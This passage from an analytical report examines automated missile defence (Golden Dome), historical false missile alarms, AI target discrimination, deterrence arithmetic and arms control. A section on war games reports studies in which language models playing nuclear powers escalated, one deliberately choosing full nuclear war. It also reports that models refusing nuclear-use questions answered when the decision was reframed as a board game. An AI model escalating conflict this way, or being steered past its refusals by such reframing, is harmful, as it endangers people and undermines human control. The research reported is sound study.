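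Engineers then added software to recognise the error if it happened again. The error recurred on 6 June, and the software failed to identify it immediately, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The GAO reported in 1981 that further changes should prevent a repeat of the 1979 and 1980 errors. Its 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, said that false events were still occurring.

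On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five missile launches from the United States. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, although his crew had checked the equipment and found no fault. The satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches, and Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

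*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated", although Petrov is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm had probably reached the General Staff automatically, but Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering retaliation. At most, the leaders would probably have sent a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible.

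### What software would have done with the same data

The 1980 messages gave the number of missiles but no tracks, so an automated weapon would have had nothing to aim at. Automation could still have raised the alert level. The bomber command's duty officer alerted the crews under instructions to do so at any indication of attack, and a simple program would have done the same. Afterwards the Air Force told duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors under most conditions, which software could do in a fraction of a second.

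The 1979 data would have been more dangerous if an automated system had taken its targets from NORAD's processed display without checking the sensors. With today's GMD, the software could have fired all 44 interceptors at missiles that did not exist. If it had judged the results from the same false data, every simulated warhead would have appeared to survive, which could have prompted it to keep firing. Annett and Giordano warn about this kind of loop, in which a system checks its actions against its own output.

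Those 44 launches might have been dangerous, because Russian warning satellites could have detected dozens of large rockets leaving Alaska and California while American forces were going on alert. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked a similar question, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012): whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and start a "chain reaction". A defence official would not rule it out and hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

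The 1983 alarm would have been the hardest for software to catch, because the sensor had detected real light and the equipment checks found nothing wrong. Radar could have settled the question, but only several minutes later, when any missiles would have risen into view, and a boost-phase interceptor cannot wait that long. A second satellite would provide a much faster check, since a cloud that reflects sunlight towards one satellite is unlikely to reflect it towards another at a very different angle. The Soviet Union apparently added a second viewing angle the next year, and the Space Development Agency's planned stereo coverage should provide the same kind of check.

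Petrov's rule about five missiles would be a poor one to program into Golden Dome, because North Korea might fire only a few missiles and a strike on US leaders might also be small. Podvig thinks Soviet operators dismissed alarms partly because they knew the system was unreliable. A more reliable system would produce fewer false alarms, but its crews might be more likely to believe them.

### When the target is a satellite launch

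A space rocket and an ICBM look very similar to an infrared satellite. In the 180-second example, the defence had to fire after 60 seconds, when the missile was still far below its final speed and the software might have tracked it for only 15 seconds. The direction of launch often helps to tell the two apart. North Korea, for example, can launch a satellite southwards, away from the path to the United States. Direction helps less when Russia launches a satellite north towards a polar orbit.

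The average false-alarm rate hides this problem, because most harmless events look nothing like a missile. Suppose other countries make 150 space launches a year within the interceptors' reach, and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack:

150 × 0.001 = 0.15 mistakes a year

That is one mistaken interception about every seven years. At one mistake in 100,000, there would be one about every 670 years. The Pentagon would therefore need an error rate measured on space launches and missile tests alone.

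Countries usually announce launches in advance, and software could compare each detection with those announcements. This would prevent many mistakes, but a notice can fail to reach the people who need it. Norway announced the launch of a research rocket in January 1995, yet the rocket set off an alarm in Russia's warning system. Podvig thinks the radar operators probably never received the notice. The rocket was also much larger than earlier ones from the same site. Software that ignored every announced launch could miss an attack, since an attacker could announce a satellite launch and fire a missile instead.

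A mistaken interception could kill astronauts or destroy a military satellite. The other government would see an American weapon destroy its rocket and might not believe that software had made an error. An automatic shot at the Soviet training missile that caused the March 1980 conference would have created the same problem, even though the missile was real.

### Feigned attacks and attacks on the sensors

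Comparing two kinds of sensor can reveal that an apparent missile is only a reflection from a cloud. It would not expose a feint in which an enemy launches unarmed rockets to trigger automatic fire and use up interceptors, because both sensors would detect real rockets. A rule to fire in doubtful cases would make such feints easier, but a rule to wait could let an armed missile through.

An enemy could cause more escalation than it intended. It might launch ten unarmed rockets to use up American interceptors before a conventional war, expecting the United States to recognise the feint. American leaders would see ten incoming missiles and their own defences firing interceptors, and they could not verify that the rockets were unarmed until they landed. Requiring a person to approve the change to automatic mode would help only if that person could wait for better information.

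A state might instead attack the tracking satellites. China, for example, could do so in a war over Taiwan to help its conventional missiles reach American ships. But some of those satellites would also help defend the American homeland against nuclear missiles, so the United States could take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Losing sensors would cause such alarm, Hart and Goldwater explained, because missiles from submarines could destroy many ground sensors and command posts soon after launch, leaving little time to use them.

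The Pentagon's plan to use dozens of satellites reduces this danger, because losing one or two would leave most of the network working and give officials time to find out what had happened. Adversaries would still have a reason to attack the network, and weapons that could do so already exist. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in September 2026 that the United States has "space control" weapons in orbit.

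Iran's attacks on American radars in the Gulf in 2026 did not lead to nuclear war, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if China or Russia struck the warning network. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the United States had no reason to mistake its strikes for the start of a nuclear attack.

### Does machine speed make escalation more likely?

The argument that automation raises the risk of escalation starts by assuming that it will shorten the time between detection and action. Automating boost-phase interception is meant to do this, but automation elsewhere need not. If software finishes its analysis two minutes sooner, commanders can fire two minutes earlier or use the extra time to think.

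People must also lose a real chance to intervene. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) presents this partly as an advantage, because fast decisions can "compress opportunities for political intervention". Annett still wants a person to approve decisions that commit a country to a course of action, so that leaders can control escalation. The 1979 alarm supports that caution, because officers needed up to six minutes to dismiss it, twice as long as the missile's entire burn in the 180-second example.

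For the argument to hold, fast mistakes must also cause more harm than slow ones. Wasting an interceptor may do little harm, but a foreign rocket destroyed by mistake cannot be replaced in time to calm a crisis. This is a good reason for the firing rules to treat the two kinds of mistake differently.

Finally, for a crisis to escalate, the other side must react badly. The Space Review's article on automated decisions argues that an adversary will struggle to infer American intentions from a process that Americans themselves find hard to reconstruct. The adversary could mistake an automatic shot for one the president ordered. But if it knew the defence was automatic, it might more readily accept that the shot was a mistake, especially if the two governments had discussed the possibility beforehand.

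The claim is therefore strongest for a mistaken interception in the boost phase, where software may act before anyone can check the target. It is much weaker for nuclear retaliation, because a fast interceptor does not force a president to decide quickly whether to retaliate.

### What war games add

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about how players react to deadlines and accidents. In 21 games, three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides secretly chose an action, from surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose choice it had changed. These accidents are much like a mistaken interception, which the other side cannot distinguish from a deliberate attack.

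Accidents happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident worsened an already extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat alone, the other backed down 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 450 was the first use of a nuclear weapon and 1,000 was full nuclear war. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the scenarios may have caused part of the difference. The deadlines also set the turn on which a losing side would be defeated and did not give the model less time to think, so the result is better evidence about how the model acts when facing defeat than about the effects of machine speed.

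In an earlier experiment, summarised in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation during a simulated 14-day crisis. The wording and rules of a game can strongly affect such results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use but played when the researchers presented the same decision as a board game. Only one side had nuclear weapons in that game, and launching them was always the best move under its rules.

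The results of these experiments are more relevant to advisers who might ask a language model what to do after an alarm than to missile-defence software, which none of the experiments tested. A program that sorts tracks is not used to negotiate or to protect a country's reputation, and the Pentagon has not publicly proposed letting a language model make the president's decisions.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) also studied people in *Human vs. Machine*, dividing 214 national security experts into 48 teams and giving them a crisis near Taiwan involving a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. Neither this information nor the crew's training made a statistically detectable difference to the teams' choices. With only about 24 teams in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But if the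 finding holds, publishing an error rate will not be enough to make commanders use a weapon more cautiously.

In the second part of the game, the weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. The teams' responses depended on whether China then tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo. That suggests a government whose defence system misfires should worry about the messages the two sides exchange next, as well as the shot itself. Language models also played the game, but the newest was GPT-4o, which is now well behind current models.

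People may also want automation because it makes a threat more believable. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) used survey experiments to study automated nuclear systems and, as Payne reports, found that automation may make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. According to Podvig, Soviet officials in the 1980s considered switching on an automatic retaliation system in a crisis and telling the adversary it was on, but the leadership did not support the idea and the system never operated that way.

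### How a defence could buy time

Good sensors and a working defence could give leaders a reason to wait, which is the best reply to fears of escalation. American radars in the early 1960s provided about 15 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack. Infrared satellites later extended that to 25 to 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive. The extra time matters because, according to Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, a president would have had only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Gates wrote that during one of the false alarms, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned that other sensors had detected no launches.

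Leaders with an interceptor can also use those minutes to fire at the suspected missile and postpone the nuclear decision. If the alarm is false, they have wasted an interceptor. If it is real and the interceptor hits, they can decide how to respond without having lost a city or their command posts.

How much pressure this removes depends on the attack. If the defence had an 84% chance of stopping each of five warheads, as in the earlier reliability example, and the chances were independent, it would stop all five only 42% of the time:

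0.84⁵ = 0.42

On average, fewer than one warhead would get through, but a president who feared losing the command system might still not want to wait. Against hundreds of warheads, the defence would offer much less reassurance. Leaders would also have to trust the defence, and its test record gives them little reason to.

Wright proposes a simpler way to gain time: remove the option of launching nuclear missiles on warning alone. He calculated in 2015 that even if Russia destroyed all 450 American ICBMs in their silos, the United States would still have 1,050 warheads on submarine missiles. If those are enough to deter an attack, a president doesn't need to launch the ICBMs before the warning is confirmed. The Soviet practice of waiting for explosions, which Podvig considers perhaps the most important protection against false alarms, followed similar reasoning.

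However, submarines cannot protect the leaders who must order a launch. A surprise strike on Washington could leave hundreds of warheads at sea and nobody with clear authority to use them. Golden Dome's planned defence against decapitation strikes could reduce the fear of losing that authority, even if it could stop only a few missiles. This argument supports a small defence around the leadership more than it supports automatic interceptors over another country's launch sites, where a mistake could start a crisis.

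## Effects on nuclear deterrence and arms racing

A missile defence can influence a rival's choices years before any crisis. A country that expects interceptors to stop some of its warheads may build more warheads or plan to fire them sooner. Critics of Golden Dome fear both reactions. Its supporters think it would deter attacks that the threat of retaliation might not prevent.

### Retaliation, denial and stability

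Deterrence by retaliation discourages an attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes deterrence by denial as discouraging an attack by making it look futile. Nuclear powers have relied mainly on retaliation, which requires a secure second strike, meaning that enough weapons would survive an attack to strike back. When each side recognises that both have this capability, the result is mutual assured destruction, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019).

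First-strike stability exists when neither side would fare much better by attacking first than by waiting. Arms-race stability exists when neither side needs more weapons to stay confident that it could retaliate. Two rivals can have one without the other. If each added a hundred well-hidden missiles a year, they would be in an arms race, but neither would have much reason to strike first.

### The ABM Treaty

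By 1967 the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow and the United States was planning its own. At a summit that June, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that each side would respond to the other's defences by adding offensive missiles, so neither would be safer. Kosygin replied that defences save lives. American engineers were already developing missiles with several warheads each, partly to overwhelm Soviet interceptors.

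Both governments accepted McNamara's reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. They gave up nationwide defences and limited themselves to two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. They also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space, and restricted large radars. Radars and silos take years to build, and satellites can photograph them, so each side could check that the other was complying.

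Some evidence suggests that the ABM Treaty restrained offensive weapons too. In 1968 the Soviet Union had fielded a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), which would put a warhead into a partial orbit so that it could approach from the south, behind American radars. Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, write that the treaty removed a key motive for the weapon. But the Soviet Union only began dismantling it in 1982, after a second agreement, SALT II, had banned such weapons, so the ABM Treaty does not fully explain its removal.

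President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. He argued that the treaty belonged to the Cold War and prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

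### The argument that a defence encourages a first strike

The argument has four premises:

1. A surprise attack could destroy most of a country's nuclear weapons before it used them.
2. A limited defence would stop only a small share of a full attack but most of a weakened retaliation.
3. Both sides would therefore do much better by striking first.
4. Leaders who believed that war was coming would act on that difference.

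Suppose one country has 300 warheads and its rival has 100 interceptors. The rival fires two interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor hits 70% of the time, so a pair stops 91% of the warheads it engages. If the first country strikes first, the rival has enough interceptors to engage 50 warheads:

300 − (50 × 0.91) = about 255 arrive

If the rival strikes first and leaves only 30 warheads, it can engage them all:

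30 × 0.09 = about 3 arrive

The defence stops 15% of the full attack and 91% of the retaliation. The country with the interceptors could reduce the number of warheads that hit it from 255 to 3 by attacking first. The other country also has a reason to attack first, because only 3 of its warheads would get through if it waited and was attacked.

Most of this difference comes from the first strike. With no defence, the numbers would be 300 and 30. The interceptors matter if a leader would be deterred by 30 nuclear explosions but not by three.

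The rival could also fire all 100 interceptors at the 30 survivors, three or four at each. On average 0.6 warheads would get through, and the chance that none did would rise from 6% to 53%. The rival would then have no interceptors left for a second wave.

### How well the premises hold

A 70% hit rate is generous for a defence that has never faced realistic decoys. At 30%, about 15 of the 30 surviving warheads would arrive. Decoys could let even more through. If each warhead travelled with five convincing decoys, the defender would see 180 objects but could engage only 50, and about 22 warheads would get through.

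The assumption that only 30 warheads survive is just as important. A Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles with up to six warheads each. If one fully loaded submarine escaped the first strike, it could fire 96 warheads, and about 50 would arrive. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (Hecla and Kemp, 2026) reports that experts do not expect Russia to lose its ability to retaliate soon, despite growing American defences. The example fits China better. China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024, by the Pentagon's estimate, and has fewer missile submarines than Russia. Either country could also fire its missiles on warning, before the attacking warheads landed.

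The record of how leaders behave is mixed. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons that could reach its rival than the Soviet Union did, White House aides planned a first strike, but President John F. Kennedy did not use the plan. A president considering a first strike today would also have to trust a missile defence that had never faced a nuclear attack. Still, according to *Out of the Loop Again*, Soviet leaders took the possibility of an American first strike seriously enough to build a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk.

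The fourth premise therefore gives little reason to expect an attack. The fear of a first strike is more useful for explaining why rivals add warheads and prepare to launch quickly, since they could do both without believing an attack was likely.

### What AI could change

Better discrimination could make a thin defence much more effective. In the example with five decoys per warhead, 22 warheads arrive if the defender cannot tell them apart and about 3 if it can, with the same number of interceptors. Rivals cannot photograph a classifier as they can a silo, and a software update might take weeks where a new radar takes years. Cautious planners in Moscow or Beijing would therefore have to assume that the software works well. What the software might achieve is conjecture, because the MDA has published no error rates.

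AI could also shrink the nuclear force that survives a first strike. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani about AI and deterrence in 2026, lists three ways to undermine a second strike: destroy the weapons, disable the networks that carry orders to them, or strengthen missile defences. Destroying the weapons, which military planners call counterforce, depends on finding the mobile launchers and submarines that countries hide.

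AI can already search satellite images quickly. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri used a neural network to look for anti-aircraft missile sites across about 90,000 km² of China, cutting the search from about 60 hours to 42 minutes. But those sites stay in one place and have a distinctive layout. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within a circle of about 1,250 km² after half an hour, roughly the flight time of an ICBM.

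Launchers also look like other large vehicles. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argue that there are too few images of mobile nuclear launchers to train a program to distinguish them from commercial trucks, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Suppose 100 launchers are hidden among 100,000 trucks, and a classifier finds 95% of the launchers but wrongly flags 1% of the trucks. It would flag 95 launchers and 1,000 trucks. Even if analysts removed every truck from the list, five launchers would remain undetected on average, and the chance of finding all 100 would be below 1% if the misses were independent.

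The 2026 war with Iran shows that a disarming strike is still far from achievable in practice. By Israel's own count, nearly a third of Iran's launchers were still usable after more than two weeks of bombing. To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's launchers in less than an hour.

Submarines are even harder to find. Institute for Law & AI commentary notes that advanced AI might improve sensors dramatically, but the sea limits how much usable information about engine noise reaches them. An attacker would need to find every submarine at the same time, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. No country is publicly known to be able to do this.

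AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposing view, that a country with a large enough lead in AI might manage a disarming strike. There is good reason to doubt this, because by the article's own account the attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, all at once.

With missile defence, an attacker would not need to find every launcher in a counterforce strike if it expected interceptors to stop the last few warheads. If better tracking cut the number of surviving warheads from 30 to 10, the attacker could fire ten interceptors at each, and in theory almost none would get through. The plan could still fail if the attacker missed one submarine.

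Rivals may respond before anyone knows whether the technology works. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about progress in AI, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks countries take with nuclear weapons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warns that countries can offset better reconnaissance by expanding their nuclear forces, which leads to arms races.

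### Coercion, accidents and decapitation

In April testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), Pentagon officials described Golden Dome as a defence against "accidental, unauthorized, rogue, decapitation, and coercive attacks" that would complement nuclear deterrence and complicate an enemy's planning. They do not present it as a way to survive retaliation after an American first strike.

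A coercive attack uses a few missiles to frighten a government into giving way. A speaker in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* imagined China firing one shot at the United States during an invasion of Taiwan to test American resolve. A president might be unwilling to start a nuclear war over one missile, especially if it carried a conventional warhead, so the threat of retaliation might not deter such an attack.

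A small defence could help here. If it stopped 91% of warheads, an attacker who wanted a 90% chance of getting at least one through would have to fire 25. Launching 25 missiles would look like the start of a nuclear war, which the attacker hoped to avoid. But the attacker might choose another weapon. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with short-range drones hidden in cargo trucks, and no missile shield would have stopped them.

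The case for defending against accidental or unauthorised launches is simpler, because threats cannot deter an accident. A few interceptors might save a city and would not endanger Russia's ability to retaliate.

A decapitation strike would be harder to defend against. Wright and Fetter estimate that an attacker would need only five warheads, or ten to allow for failures, to strike the main American leaders, command centres and command aircraft. Interceptors might stop ordinary ballistic warheads, but a FOBS weapon could orbit at about 120 km, where air friction would blind the heat sensors on current midcourse interceptors. It would reach Washington from the nearest Russian missile base in 18.5 minutes, compared with about 30 for an ICBM on a normal path. If the attacker disguised the weapon as a satellite, the warning time might shrink to a few minutes.

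Golden Dome's first stage, which connects existing systems, would therefore leave open one route for a decapitation strike. Wright and Fetter think an adversary would risk such a strike only if it already expected an American nuclear attack. They also suggest that in a crisis the United States could plan its responses in advance or move the president or possible successors to aircraft or protected sites. Either step would make retaliation more likely, whichever weapon the attacker used.

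### Whether rivals can verify a limited aim

Guetlein's aim for the first stage is much narrower than Trump's order, which also covers attacks by Russia and China. Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare for what the system could do in 2035, whatever its director intends now.

Rival states can check some things about American missile defences for themselves. Russia can count interceptor silos and see that 44 interceptors, or even 100, could not stop an attack with more than a thousand warheads. It could also track American space-based interceptors, whose orbits determine which launch sites they can reach. In the earlier example, the satellites stayed between 45° north and 45° south, and their interceptors had a range of about 600 km, so they could reach roughly 50° north. Russia's southernmost silo field, near 51° north, would be just out of range.

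China does not have the same reassurance, because its three large new silo fields lie between about 40° and 42° north, almost the same latitude as North Korea. A constellation able to stop ten North Korean missiles could also try to stop about ten from a Chinese field. China has around 300 of these silos and could overwhelm such a defence with a full attack, but perhaps not with the missiles that survived an American first strike.

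*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that a country reassure its rivals by building weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. This would work less well for missile defence, because the country could strike first with other weapons and use its interceptors only against the retaliation. Limiting the number of interceptors would address the fear of such a strike more directly, though it would not cover improvements in software.

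### What Russia and China have said and built

In March 2018, Putin presented several new weapons as answers to the defences the United States had built since leaving the ABM Treaty. They included the Sarmat ICBM, which he said could attack over either pole, the Avangard glider, the Poseidon nuclear-powered torpedo and the Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile.

Russian media date the Burevestnik programme to 2001, the year Bush announced the withdrawal. More than a dozen launches failed before 2020, and an explosion during the recovery of a test missile killed at least five people in August 2019. In October 2025 Russia claimed a flight of 14,000 km in 15 hours. That averages about 930 km/h, which fits Hecla and Kemp's finding that the missile is subsonic. Norwegian officials confirmed that the missile had flown much further than before.

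Hecla and Kemp think Russia wants the missile for prestige and as insurance against future American defences. Missile defence was probably one cause of Russia's new weapons, but it cannot be the only one, because Russia could already overwhelm the American system with ordinary missiles.

A better defence would strengthen that cause. Wright and Fetter consider a FOBS that carries a third as many warheads as ordinary missiles but gets all of them through. The FOBS becomes the better choice once fewer than a third of ordinary warheads would penetrate. If the defence in the earlier example worked as assumed and had enough interceptors for every warhead, only 9% would penetrate. An effective defence against ballistic missiles could therefore lead a rival to choose a weapon that gives less warning.

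China's build-up is difficult to attribute to Golden Dome. In 2021, before Trump's order, researchers found the new silo fields in satellite images and China tested a glider released from orbit. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. American officials describe Golden Dome as a response to such build-ups. Vergun (2026) reports in *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* that Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, told Congress that rivals were already expanding their arsenals.

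The dates support Berkowitz on Golden Dome, but they do not rule out that China was responding to earlier American defences, which had grown to 44 interceptors by 2017. China may also have wanted more survivable missiles, greater status or more leverage over Taiwan. Its government has said little about its reasons, so outsiders cannot say how much each one mattered.

In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched ICBM. The next month, its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a conference in Geneva that China had tested ICBMs only three times, according to Sputnik's *中國裁軍大使：駁斥美方導彈試射指責，中方善意不容綁架* (2026). He was presumably counting only long flights over the ocean. He accused the United States of abandoning treaties and spending heavily on nuclear forces, but Sputnik's report does not connect the test with Golden Dome.

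Both governments object to the programme itself, which they called "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025. In October 2026 a Russian foreign ministry official said the programme would soon put weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026). Neither country is publicly known to have begun developing a new weapon because of Golden Dome. Such weapons can take a decade or more to develop, so it is too early to conclude that neither will.

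### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It did not limit missile defences, although the two countries acknowledged in its preamble that offensive and defensive weapons affect each other. Without the cap, either country can respond to new interceptors by loading more warheads onto missiles it already has.

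Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, well before the treaty expired, but promised to respect its limits. The State Department judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, and later said he wanted a new and better treaty, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

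Six days after New START expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said his country would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, but there are no inspections to verify this. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster if the Americans began a race.

The main obstacle to a new treaty is disagreement about who should join. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL reported. He wanted to address China's growing stockpile and all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including shorter-range ones. China refused to negotiate, arguing that the United States and Russia, which have much larger arsenals, should cut theirs first.

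By August, Washington had declined to hold talks under current conditions, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September, the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no negotiations on cutting weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

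A dialogue could still produce useful measures, such as notification of interceptor tests. Moscow would find it much harder to accept a treaty that capped Russian warheads without limiting Golden Dome.

### Nitze's test at current prices

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, said a missile defence should be deployed only if it could survive an attack and was "cost-effective at the margin". The second condition means each addition to the defence must cost less than the offence needed to beat it. If adding missiles is cheaper, a rival can keep cancelling out the defence, and both sides end up with more weapons.

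The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $4.2 billion for 114 Standard Missile-3 Block IIA interceptors, according to Liang (2026), in *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*:

4,200 ÷ 114 = about $37 million each

The Pentagon paid almost the same price for each interceptor the year before, when it bought only 12, so the much larger order has not made them cheaper. The table shows the cost of firing two at every object the defence cannot rule out, using the classifier from the earlier example, with a 95% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate.

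| What one enemy missile releases | Interceptors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead, no decoys | 2 | $74 million |
| One warhead and 20 decoys, with the classifier | about 6 | about $220 million |
| One warhead and 20 decoys, with no discrimination | 42 | $1.5 billion |

Russia and China do not publish the price of their ICBMs, but the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that its own new ICBM, the Sentinel, would cost a little over $200 million per missile, including silos and command centres. Against a missile that expensive, the defence passes the test if there are no decoys. If there are decoys, it roughly breaks even with the classifier and fails badly without it. Good discrimination software could therefore reduce the cost of defence more than a cheaper interceptor would.

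An attacker has cheaper options than building a new missile. Now that New START has expired, Russia could add stored warheads to missiles already in their silos. Each extra warhead would require another $74 million in interceptors, assuming two Block IIAs per warhead. Two may not be enough, because the Block IIA has intercepted an ICBM-class target only once. A rival could also improve its decoys until the classifier failed to distinguish them from warheads.

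The cost ratio is far worse for space-based interceptors. *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* (Liang, 2025) reports that the low end of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for a constellation able to stop a small number of North Korean ICBMs is $161 billion over 20 years. Even if that number were ten, the defence would cost at least $16 billion for each missile it could stop, about 75 times the price of a Sentinel. Guetlein said in July 2025 that the physics was proven but he had yet to show he could build the interceptors economically and in large numbers. By August 2026, Defense One (2026) was reporting that boost-phase interceptors might be too costly for the final design.

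A defence that fails Nitze's test can still be worth buying. Paying $1.5 billion to save a city from one missile would be a bargain if the attacker had only a few. The United States can also outspend North Korea many times over, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani put its economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's. China has a far larger economy than Russia and is already building missiles quickly, so the United States could not count on outspending it.
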